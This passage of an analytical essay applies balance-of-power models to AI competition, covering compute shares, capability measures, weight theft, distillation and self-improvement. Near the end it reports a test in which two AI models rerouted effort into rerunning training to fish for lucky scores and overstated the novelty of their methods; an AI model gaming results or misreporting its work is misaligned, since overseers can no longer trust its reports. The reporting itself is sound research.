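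But Washington can punish a company in ways that no competitor can. After a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran. Segal concludes that whether firms or the state govern AI remains an open question. The case fully supports neither answer, because the government could punish the company but still depended on its product.

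In September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a voluntary safety accord. Its terms include internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. That would treat the companies as subjects of a single actor rather than as separate actors that might refuse.

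The Chinese state and its companies come closer to a single actor. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party is in command, though the firms' interests do not always match the state's. Washington may have little wish to act jointly with Beijing. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports the president's refusal that autumn.

The sensible choice of actor depends on the conflict. For a price war, a merger or a contest for staff, it is the company. For export controls, sabotage by an intelligence service or a military threat, it is the state together with the companies it can direct. A government and its own companies should rarely appear as rivals in the same vector of compute, because the companies would hold almost all the compute and count as predominant, even though the government could send police to their data centres.

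### One landscape, counted in several ways

The choice of what to count matters more than small errors in the figures. In an illustrative world with 100 units of compute, five American companies own 24, 18, 12, 10 and 8 units, and China and its companies own 10. Many small owners hold the remaining 18 and are left out here. The totals for the United States and China match Epoch AI's recent shares, but the division among the five companies is invented, as are the amounts used by the three leading developers, which rent part of their compute from the five.

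| Who counts as an actor | Units | What the essential-actor theorem implies |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, each with its companies | (72, 10) | The United States is predominant and can eliminate China |
| The three leading developers, by what they use | (9, 8, 6) | All three survive |
| The five largest owners | (24, 18, 12, 10, 8) | All five survive |
| The five owners and China | (24, 18, 12, 10, 10, 8) | All six survive |

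The first and last rows describe the same chips. If Washington can direct all five companies, China faces an actor seven times its size. If the companies act independently, China's 10 units are enough to make it essential, because it can form a winning coalition of 42 out of 82 units with the largest and smallest companies, and that coalition would lose its majority if any of the three left. China's safety in the model therefore depends on how far the American government controls the companies, which the compute figures do not measure.

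If chip packaging were the resource, Taiwan would be predominant. Almost all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants there, and Epoch AI uses this fact to track them through customs records. But nobody thinks Taiwan could eliminate the United States, which is a good reason to distrust any single input as a measure of power.

The AI world that Segal calls "bipolar" is bipolar by count, with two great powers holding 75 and 15 per cent of the resource in the table, but in the 1986 models the second, China, has no defence. Even if the European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea joined China with all the rest of the resource, that side would have 25 per cent. China remains safe because it has nuclear weapons and a large army, which a vector of compute leaves out.

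### Capability as the measure

One could measure what the AI can do instead of its inputs. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed *perplexity* as a common measure for comparing developers and informing shared safety standards. It measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely words. If the probability is always one quarter, its perplexity is 4. The logarithm of perplexity is the *loss*, which developers try to reduce in *pretraining*, the first stage of training.

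Pachocki wanted to slow development, not to rank rivals. Under his proposal, companies would adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea. A researcher at the evaluation group METR commented that perplexity is a better basis for limits than compute, because much recent progress comes from using compute more efficiently (Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

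Anthropic replied in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" but finds three drawbacks to using it as a limit. (Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer; Morton Kaplan wrote the six rules.) Loss doesn't capture what models gain from *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in which they learn by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train or test. And a limit on loss would encourage them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to gain capability.

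A Japanese summary, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives figures for the first objection. The last column is a general capability index that Anthropic uses.

| OpenAI model | Loss, approximately | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but only the third-highest score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

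Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on pretraining. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as it did at the frontier (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If closed models behave the same way, a cap would at best halve the speed of progress. That would still be a large effect, but progress outside pretraining might speed up once it was the only kind allowed.

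Lower perplexity does not even guarantee more correct predictions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the less accurate of two models can have the lower perplexity. For example, suppose two models each choose between two answers. The first always chooses the right one, but with only 51 per cent confidence. The second is right nine times in ten and always has 99 per cent confidence in its choice. The first has a perplexity of 1.96 and the second 1.60, so the less accurate model scores better.

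The greatest difficulty for a balance-of-power model is comparing actors. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured loss on their own computer code, so the curves can show whose loss is falling faster but not which company is ahead. Even one company's curve is hard to interpret. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous years, but the philosopher Toby Ord has wondered whether the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement.

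Capability may decide a contest, but capability scores also cannot serve as resources, because their zero point is a convention. If three developers score 160, 155 and 150, each has about a third of the total. If the makers of the index had set its zero 148 points higher, the same developers would score 12, 7 and 2, and the first would be predominant with 57 per cent. Allies' scores also cannot be added together as their armies can, since two developers with models that score 150 do not together have a model that scores 300.

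### When nobody knows the numbers

The theorems assume that every actor knows every other actor's strength. This is far from true for AI, as a study of Huawei's data centre campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) used satellite images to count the cooling units on the roofs, and from these estimated that four buildings could supply 286 megawatts to computers. It then estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months for delivery.

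Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. The confidence interval corresponds to 3 to 12 per cent, before counting any uncertainty about the size of Colossus 2. Large sites are also easier to estimate than the rest of the world's AI compute. The more than 60 that Epoch AI tracked in July 2026, three of them in China, represent about 27 per cent of deployed AI compute worldwide, according to Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*.

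An error of this size matters most when an actor holds close to half of the total. Suppose its rivals know their own strength, and their estimate of the actor's strength is within a factor of two of the true figure nine times out of ten. If the actor has 45 of 100 units, they will wrongly conclude about 32 per cent of the time that it is predominant. At 40 units the figure is 17 per cent, and at 30 it is 2 per cent. Errors about individual sites partly cancel when an observer adds up many of them, but a wrong guess about chip speed distorts the estimate for every site in the same direction.

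Such mistakes can make the pre-emptive gift fail. At (40, 35, 25), actor 3 saves itself by giving actor 1 10 units, which brings actor 1 to half the total. If actor 3 believes that actor 1 has only 36, it calculates half the total as 48 and gives 12. The real division becomes (52, 35, 13), which makes actor 1 predominant, the outcome the gift was meant to prevent. If actor 3 overestimates actor 1 at 44, it gives 8, which leaves actor 1 at 48, below half the total and still able to join an attack.

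Uncertainty about an actor's resources can also protect weaker actors. In Wagner's war, actor 2 had five weeks to change sides. If actor 1 might secretly have 48 units instead of 40, the total could be 108, which would put actor 1 only 6 units short of half. Actor 2 could then count on only three weeks, so it has more reason to stay out of the attack. This works only if actor 2 puts its survival first and recognizes how uncertain its estimate of actor 1's resources is.

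Governments are often more confident than that. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI, unlike planes or missiles, "escapes easy counting", so two sides may go to war, each expecting to win. This is Fearon's problem of private information. If one side puts its chance of victory at 60 per cent and the other puts its own at 65, no bargain satisfies both unless their combined losses from war would be at least a quarter of the value of the stake.

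Secrecy makes such disagreement likely. Anthropic's December charts included three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, the last of which was clearly more capable than its best public model. Before the charts appeared, a rival that tested only public models would have underestimated Anthropic's progress by months. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer view of its position, but thought shared safety measures justified doing so.

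Some conclusions hold despite this uncertainty. For example, the United States and its companies have well over half of the compute on every recent estimate. But conclusions that depend on exact shares do not hold up. If the largest of the five owners has 30 units instead of 24, the smallest stops being essential, because the largest can win with any one of the other three. An outsider could easily make an error of that size, and the smallest owner would not learn from its own accounts that its position had changed.

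## Stolen model weights as a transfer of resources

Theft of model weights can also change a developer's position relative to its rivals without changing its own resources. A conqueror gains a province because the victim loses it, but a developer whose weights a rival has copied still has its model, chips and staff, and may not notice the theft. The total amount of capability goes up, whereas the 1986 theorems assume a fixed total, so one actor's gain is always another's loss.

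### What a thief gains and lacks

Model weights are the result of the compute, data and research that went into training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids such costs and can use the model without restrictions or monitoring, while the owner can cut off a customer who pays to use the same model.

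Besides the weights, a thief needs only the model's architecture and enough compute to run the model, according to RAND. The architecture is the structure that the weights fit into, and the thief may be able to work it out from the weights. In 2024, RAND estimated that the compute cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). At that price, a billion words would cost less than $7,000, and the $78 million saved on training would pay for about 12 trillion words. A thief that wants the model for a few secret projects therefore gets it almost free, but one that wants to supply a whole economy still has to find enough chips.

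Running costs matter more if models improve mainly by doing more computation each time someone uses them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a case in which training stays at about the level of GPT-4 while this computation grows a hundredfold. A thief that used the model on a large scale would then spend far more running it than it had saved on training. The saving also shrinks over time, because the cost of training an equally good model falls about fourfold each year. A model that costs $100 million to reproduce today would cost about $6 million in two years.

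The thief also lacks the owner's staff and later versions. Suppose the leader's models double in quality every year, and a rival with no progress of its own copies the newest one each January. The rival's model then matches the leader's at the start of each year but is only half as good by the end. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that a thief must be skilled enough to use and improve what it has stolen, though AI systems may increasingly supply that skill.

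A stolen research method can be worth more than a stolen model, because the thief can also apply it to its own later models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that such know-how has no single location to protect, because it exists in code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation can reveal some of it.

### Reaching the leader's level

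In the following examples, each number is an actor's overall capability, and a thief has enough compute to match the leader. At (60, 25, 15), actor 1 is predominant and can eliminate both rivals. If actor 2 steals actor 1's model, the vector becomes (60, 60, 15). The total rises from 100 to 135, so a majority now takes more than 67.5 units, and actor 1 can no longer win alone with its 60. Any two actors can defeat the third, so all three are essential and therefore safe from elimination.

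If actor 2 had seized the same 35 units from actor 1 by force, the result would have been (25, 60, 15), with actor 2 predominant. Copying leaves no actor predominant if the thief only reaches the leader's level. A predominant actor must have more than all the others combined, and after the theft the leader and the thief are tied for the most.

Copying can still endanger an actor that had no part in the theft. At (42, 28, 20, 10), all four actors are essential, because the strongest and the weakest together have 52 units and the middle two have 48. If actor 2 copies actor 1's model, the vector becomes (42, 42, 20, 10), and a majority requires more than 57 units. Any two of the top three can now win without actor 4, even though it still has 10 units. The three could divide its resources to reach (46, 45, 23, 0), where they are all safe.

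The next table shows what happens if other actors copy the model.

| Who copies actor 1's model | Result | Actor that is no longer essential |
|---|---|---|
| Actor 2 | (42, 42, 20, 10) | 4 |
| Actor 3 | (42, 28, 42, 10) | 4 |
| Actor 4 | (42, 28, 20, 42) | 3 |
| Actors 2 and 3 | (42, 42, 42, 10) | 4 |
| Actors 2 and 4 | (42, 42, 20, 42) | 3 |
| Actors 3 and 4 | (42, 28, 42, 42) | 2 |
| Actors 2, 3 and 4 | (42, 42, 42, 42) | None |

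The weakest of the three actors is in danger unless all of them have a copy of the model. Each therefore has a reason to steal the model to avoid being the last one without it, and this reason has little to do with catching the leader.

A public leak has the effect shown in the last row, at least for actors with enough compute. By 2024, RAND had counted one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. Its examples are a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024.

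Some developers publish their weights deliberately. The blog post *Securing AI from exfiltration* notes that most of the known frontier models from China are published, so nobody needs to steal them. Suppose the actors start at (42, 28, 20, 10) and actor 2 publishes its model. This lifts the two weaker actors to its level, giving (42, 28, 28, 28). If actor 2 then copies actor 1's model, the result is (42, 42, 28, 28). Actors 2 and 3 have exactly half of the 140 units, so they still need actor 4. The published model has narrowly protected actor 4 from the effects of the theft.

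### A thief with more compute than the leader

Suppose an actor's power is its compute times the quality of its model, measured by how much useful work the model does per unit of compute. An actor that steals the leader's model weights can then overtake the leader if it has more compute.

| | Quality × compute | Power at first | After actor 2 copies actor 1's model | After actor 1 also gives its model to actor 3 |
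|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor 1 | 3 × 14 | 42 | 42 | 42 |
| Actor 2 | 1 × 26 | 26 | 78 | 78 |
| Actor 3 | 2 × 15 | 30 | 30 | 45 |

Actor 2 starts as the weakest of the three, but after the theft it has 78 units against its rivals' combined 72, so it is predominant. Its rivals have only until it gets the stolen model running to react, whereas the other actors in Wagner's war had weeks while the conqueror absorbed its victim.

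Actor 1 can respond by giving actor 3 a copy of its AI model. The older balance-of-power models do not allow this, because a state that gives an ally a province or gold no longer has it. With the copy, actors 1 and 3 have 87 units together and can defeat actor 2. However, actor 1 must find out about the theft in time, and afterwards actor 3 is slightly stronger than actor 1 and still has the model.

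Once everyone has the best model, power depends only on compute. Theft therefore helps an actor most if it has many chips and a poor model. China does not fit that description well, since the United States has five times as much compute on Segal's figures. If American models were one and a half times as good as Chinese ones, the United States would have 7.5 times as much power by this measure. Stealing the best American model would reduce that only to five times.

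### Secret copies and permanent ones

A victim that does not know about a theft may overestimate its lead. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival's hidden cyberattack has already compromised it. Suppose that a secret theft changes the distribution of strength from (60, 25, 15) to (60, 60, 15), and that the odds in a war between two actors are proportional to their strength. Actor 1 thinks it has a 71 per cent chance of defeating actor 2, while actor 2 knows that its own chance is 50 per cent. These add up to 121 per cent, so no bargain can satisfy both unless their combined losses from fighting would be at least a fifth of the stake.

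Actor 2 could correct the mistake by revealing that it has the model, but then actor 1 would look for the weakness that made the theft possible. Japan had a similar reason in 1904 not to explain to Russia how it planned to win.

A peace treaty also cannot easily reverse the theft of model weights. Everyone can see when a defeated state hands back a province, but *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a state might be unable to prove it had deleted every copy of a model, even if it had. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and ordinary training already leaves many copies on different chips. The two sides could still agree on compensation, perhaps in chips, but they could not verify that the division of power was back to what it had been before the theft.

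### The dilemma of a secure lead

Katzke and Futerman argue that if rivals can steal from a state racing to superintelligence, they may keep pace, so its lead does not last, and that if they cannot, they may attack before the project succeeds. The argument assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, for example by making a rival's nuclear forces useless. A rival that expected this might risk a limited strike on data centres or chip factories, since waiting would leave it defenceless.

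Tighter security, such as cutting computers off from outside networks and watching staff closely, usually means concentrating the work in a few places, which a rival can destroy more easily. It may also put off talented researchers, and it may still fail. Even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in secret, leaked important information to the Soviet Union.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways to escape the dilemma. Rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the leading state has no need to race them. The leading state might hide its progress, but this would be hard because rivals can watch energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. Or rivals might hold back because they think they can win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety.

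The reply to the first of these works only if a state races out of fear, as Katzke and Futerman assume it does. A government that wanted dominance or profit would have a reason to race even if its rivals were unaware of the danger.

The claim that theft lets rivals keep pace also depends on what makes superintelligence decisive. A thief with few chips remains far behind if the advantage comes from running huge numbers of copies, as in the example with compute, but may need only a few copies to keep pace if the advantage comes from a single discovery, such as a way to find hidden missile submarines.

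*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes an intermediate level of security, at which projects can keep their models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but governments can still observe and sabotage one another's work. The threat of sabotage then slows everyone down, and nobody gains a lead that rivals can stop only by war. Barnett and Scher consider this arrangement fragile and rate its risk of war as high. Governments can probably see and disrupt one another's projects as long as training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but that may change. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

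Rivals might also doubt that a lead is decisive. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that would be hard to overcome even with superintelligence. They reply that groundless fears of a first strike can still make governments quick to shoot in a crisis. Both points seem right. Protecting a government's nuclear forces gives it less reason to attack, but this prevents an attack only if the government knows its forces are safe.

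### Whether theft makes racing pointless

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by asking how large a lead domination would require. If AI progress is divided into numbered levels, an actor at level 30 may be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If domination requires a lead of many levels, rivals can prevent it by occasionally stealing the leader's models, even if they never overtake the leader.

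They express this with a table of payoffs. Two actors get 3 each if neither races and 1 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the 4 to 3 because theft and sabotage make a large lead less likely. With that change, an actor gains nothing by racing against a rival that doesn't race.

The paper says that only the order of the payoffs matters, but this step relies on an exact tie between racing alone and mutual restraint, which is worth 3. If the risk of theft lowered the payoff from racing alone only to 3.5, racing alone would still be the best choice. For example, if a lead is worth 4 when the leader keeps it and 1 when a rival copies the model, racing alone has a higher expected payoff than mutual restraint as long as the chance of theft is below one third.

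A leader whose AI systems speed up its AI research might also pull ahead before anyone could steal its model weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would increase the risk that no human controls the resulting systems. That risk is a reason to fear winning the race, but it does not show that rivals would keep up.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, which is evidence that leads are short. The figure does not show how much of the change came from copying and how much from China's own research. Similar scores are also a poor guide to how many copies of its systems each country can run.

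Even if theft prevents domination, it may make the race more dangerous. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader takes more precautions when its lead is larger. In the earlier example, with capabilities of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the leader's lead of 0.5 kept the risk of disaster to 50 per cent. If the second team copies the leader's model and also reaches 1.2, the lead disappears and disaster becomes certain. Abiri cites a fictional scenario, *AI 2027*, to make the same point, that leaked weights can eliminate a leader's margin for safety.

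### How well developers protect their weights

RAND's 2024 report introduced five security levels that others have used since. A developer at level 1 can keep out amateurs. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees, and level 5 is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states.

Outside estimates place the leading companies near the middle of this scale. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that most observers put them at level 2 or 3, and that reaching level 4 or 5 would take more than a few months of quick fixes. In *Security*, an undated talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker thought that most were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, and that a few might have started on level 4. The speaker added that none of this is public, so these estimates are informed guesses. If they are right, a determined state could probably steal a frontier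 model, and the side of the dilemma that applies today is that leads do not last.

Level 5 is still at an early stage, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first version of a standard for it. Research know-how may be even harder to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five similar security levels for it and think that most frontier developers may already take many of the measures at the lower levels. The highest levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel, remote work and conversation, and some measures might take years to put in place and need government help. These measures would help a developer protect its lead but would also slow its own research.

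### Copying a model through its answers

The best-documented copying of 2025 and 2026 was done through *distillation*, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model so that the student learns to imitate it. The copier never obtains the teacher's weights. It needs its own compute to train the student, and continued access to the teacher to keep up with later versions.

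Distillation is often legitimate. In testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google distilling its larger Gemini models into the faster, cheaper Gemini Flash models. Just Security explains that the campaigns companies disclosed in February 2026 were different because they relied on fraudulent accounts and deliberately evaded the model owners' defences.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported such campaigns that month. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between its Claude models and 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to Chinese laboratories. Google described one attack that used 100,000 queries. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that a White House memo in April accused mainly Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models.

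In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) went further and accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the companies extracted billions of tokens, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and so developed their models much faster and more cheaply. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

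That last judgement is hard to check, because the agencies do not estimate how good the Chinese models would have been without the copying. Their timeline also has at least one error. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The companies' own reports make it credible that there were large campaigns, but it is uncertain how much of China's progress came from them.

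A distilled model may be worse than the original but can still change the balance of power. The next table applies this to the earlier examples. In the last example, the gap is in model quality.

| Starting point | Effect of copying by actor 2 | How much of the gap to actor 1 it must close |
|---|---|---|
| (60, 25, 15) | Actor 1 is no longer predominant | 57% |
| (42, 28, 20, 10) | Actor 4 is no longer essential | More than 29% |
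| 3 × 14, 1 × 26 and 2 × 15 | Actor 2 becomes predominant | More than 88% |

A mediocre copy is enough to make a weak bystander dispensable, and a copy that closes a little over half the gap can end a leader's predominance. To become predominant itself, the copier needs a nearly perfect copy and much more compute than the leader. China lacks that compute advantage.

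## Self-improvement and compounding growth

Unequal growth can undo any division of resources that protects every actor today, and a simple formula gives the time this takes. An actor that steals the leader's model catches up, but falls behind again if the leader keeps growing faster.

### When the leader passes half

Suppose the leader has r of the R units and grows at a yearly rate g, while all the others grow at h. After t years the leader has r(1 + g)ᵗ and the others together have (R − r)(1 + h)ᵗ. These amounts are equal, and the leader is about to become predominant, when

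t = ln((R − r)/r) ÷ ln((1 + g)/(1 + h)).

The first logarithm measures how far the leader is behind the others combined, and the second measures how much it gains on them each year. For example, if actor 1 in (40, 35, 25) grows by 100 per cent a year and the others grow by 60 per cent, then t = ln 1.5 ÷ ln 1.25, or about 1.8 years.

| Years | Actor 1 | Actor 2 | Actor 3 | Actor 1's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
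| 0 | 40 | 35 | 25 | 40% |
| 1 | 80 | 56 | 40 | 45% |
| 1.8 | 141 | 82 | 59 | 50% |
| 2 | 160 | 90 | 64 | 51% |

Actors 2 and 3 more than double in size over this time and lose nothing to anyone. After 21 months all three actors are still essential, but a month later actor 1 can eliminate the other two.

Growth that all actors share makes no difference, however fast it is. If the others grew by 90 per cent a year instead of 60, actor 1 would need almost eight years. Its starting point matters too. If it started with 30 units instead of 40 and the others grew by 60 per cent a year, it would need 3.8 years.

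A leader can even become predominant without growing faster than its closest rival. If actors 1 and 2 both double every year and actor 3 stands still, the division after 2.3 years is (200, 175, 25). Actor 1 then has half of the total, because actor 3 has become too small to keep holding the balance between the other two.

### Acceleration, diminishing returns and imitation

The formula assumes constant growth rates, but an actor whose AI systems help build their successors may grow faster as it becomes more capable. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from the usual model of this feedback, in which capability A improves at a rate proportional to Aˣ. If x is 1, growth is exponential. If x is lower, percentage growth slows as capability rises, and if x is higher, it speeds up. The next table shows the effect on (40, 35, 25) when each actor follows the same rule independently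 and actor 1 initially grows at 100 per cent a year.

| x | Growth | Actor 1's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Slower than exponential | Falls to 38% after one year and 35% after five |
| 1 | Exponential | Stays at 40% |
| 2 | Faster than exponential | Passes 50% after eight and a half months |

In the last row, actor 1 pulls away because the rule gives the largest actor the highest percentage growth, though its method is no better than its rivals'.

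When x is above 1, the model also reaches infinite capability at a definite date. Ord considers this much harder to achieve than such models suggest, because each trip around the feedback loop takes time, which he calls the *generation time*. He proves that capability can become infinite by a definite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. In a toy model Ord takes from Solomonoff (1985), computing speed first doubles in two years. The researchers are programs that now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, speed is only 32 times higher after four years and then rises 16-fold a year.

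Some loops are very slow. For example, designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would speed up, settle at a faster exponential rate and finally level off. Growth that levels off could still endanger the leader's rivals, because at (40, 35, 25) the leader needs to gain only a factor of 1.5 on them to match their combined power.

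Accelerating growth also gives rivals less warning. Ord describes a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If actor 1's resources grew like this while the others' grew by 4 per cent a month, actor 1 would hold more than half of the total by the end of the third month. A rival that assumed actor 1's growth would stay at 10 per cent a month would have expected to have seven months before that happened.

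Accelerating growth also widens the gap between a leader and a follower a few months behind on the same path. If both grow by a steady 10 per cent a month, a leader three months ahead always has 1.3 times as much as the follower. If growth accelerates as in Ord's example, the leader has 1.6 times as much after three months, 3.9 times after six and 23 times after a year. Ord lists this widening gap among the dangers of self-improvement, because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

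Diminishing returns have the opposite effect and can stop a leader just short of half. Actor 1 in the first example gained a factor of 1.25 on its rivals in a year. Suppose the logarithm of each year's gain is 40 per cent of the previous year's. The gains then multiply to a total of 1.45, and actor 1's share levels off at 49 per cent. If the figure is 50 per cent instead, the total is 1.56, and actor 1 passes half in the fourth year. A forecaster would have to know the rate of decline precisely to tell these two cases apart.

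Imitation limits how far rivals can fall behind the leader. If every rival reaches the leader's level after a fixed lag, the leader is predominant only if the lag is longer than ln(n − 1) ÷ ln(1 + g) years, where n is the number of actors. The table gives the longest lag at which the leader is still not predominant.

| Leader's yearly growth | One rival | Two rivals | Four rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
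| 100% | None | 12 months | 24 months |
| 300% | None | 6 months | 12 months |
| 900% | None | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |

Two rivals that stay nine months behind the leader are safe while its power doubles every year, but not if it starts quadrupling every year. A single rival is never safe unless it fully catches up. Rivals that rely on imitation also have to match everything that makes the leader strong, including its chips.

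If progress levels off at a ceiling that everyone can reach, slow imitators eventually catch up. The leader's predominance is then temporary, and the others' survival depends on how the leader uses it.

### How far AI speeds up AI research

The evidence so far supports the claim that AI speeds up research more clearly than the claim that AI can do research without people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18, estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate doubled from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training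 runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs models for users.

The area where agents are weakest limits the gain. If agents did 46 per cent of a project's work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the project would finish 1.9 times as fast. The speed-up would be 1.3 times at 25 per cent and 4.8 times at 79 per cent. These figures are not strict limits, because people can also use agents for help on tasks that the agents cannot finish alone. That help is expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 of computing a day on coding agents. Such costs favour actors that already have many chips.

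METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures results instead of tasks. The evaluators spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but that much of their evidence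 came from tasks with clear answers.

The range from 1.1 to 2.9 is very wide for predicting when a leader will pass half of the total. Suppose that all three actors at (40, 35, 25) have been growing by 60 per cent a year, and that only actor 1 then speeds up. Suppose also that equal steps on the index represent equal percentage gains in resources, so that an actor moving at double the pace achieves two years' growth in one.

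| Actor 1's pace compared with before | Time until it has half |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 8.6 years |
| 1.4 times | 2.2 years |
| 1.9 times | 12 months |
| 2.9 times | 5 months |

If the others speed up equally, actor 1's share does not change. The assumption about the index may also be wrong. Ord points out that computer chess has improved steadily on the usual rating scale but exponentially when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Similarly, Epoch AI's index of the most capable models has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year, but this could represent exponential growth in what the models can do.

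Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, report a more demanding test by Epoch AI, which gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 said it did "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Both also exaggerated how new their methods were.

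Newer models still fell short of the human method, even though they had probably learned about it in training. This suggests that a rival that steals a research idea may have trouble using it, at least if AI does the work. But the test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

METR's and Epoch AI's results are compatible, because AI can make a human team twice as fast without being able to replace it. The results don't settle what comes next. Mowshowitz (2026) stresses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, and he thinks a simple extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. In March, Lambert (2026) had accepted in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but argued that it does not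 lead to a sudden take-off. Naam (2026) is also sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*.

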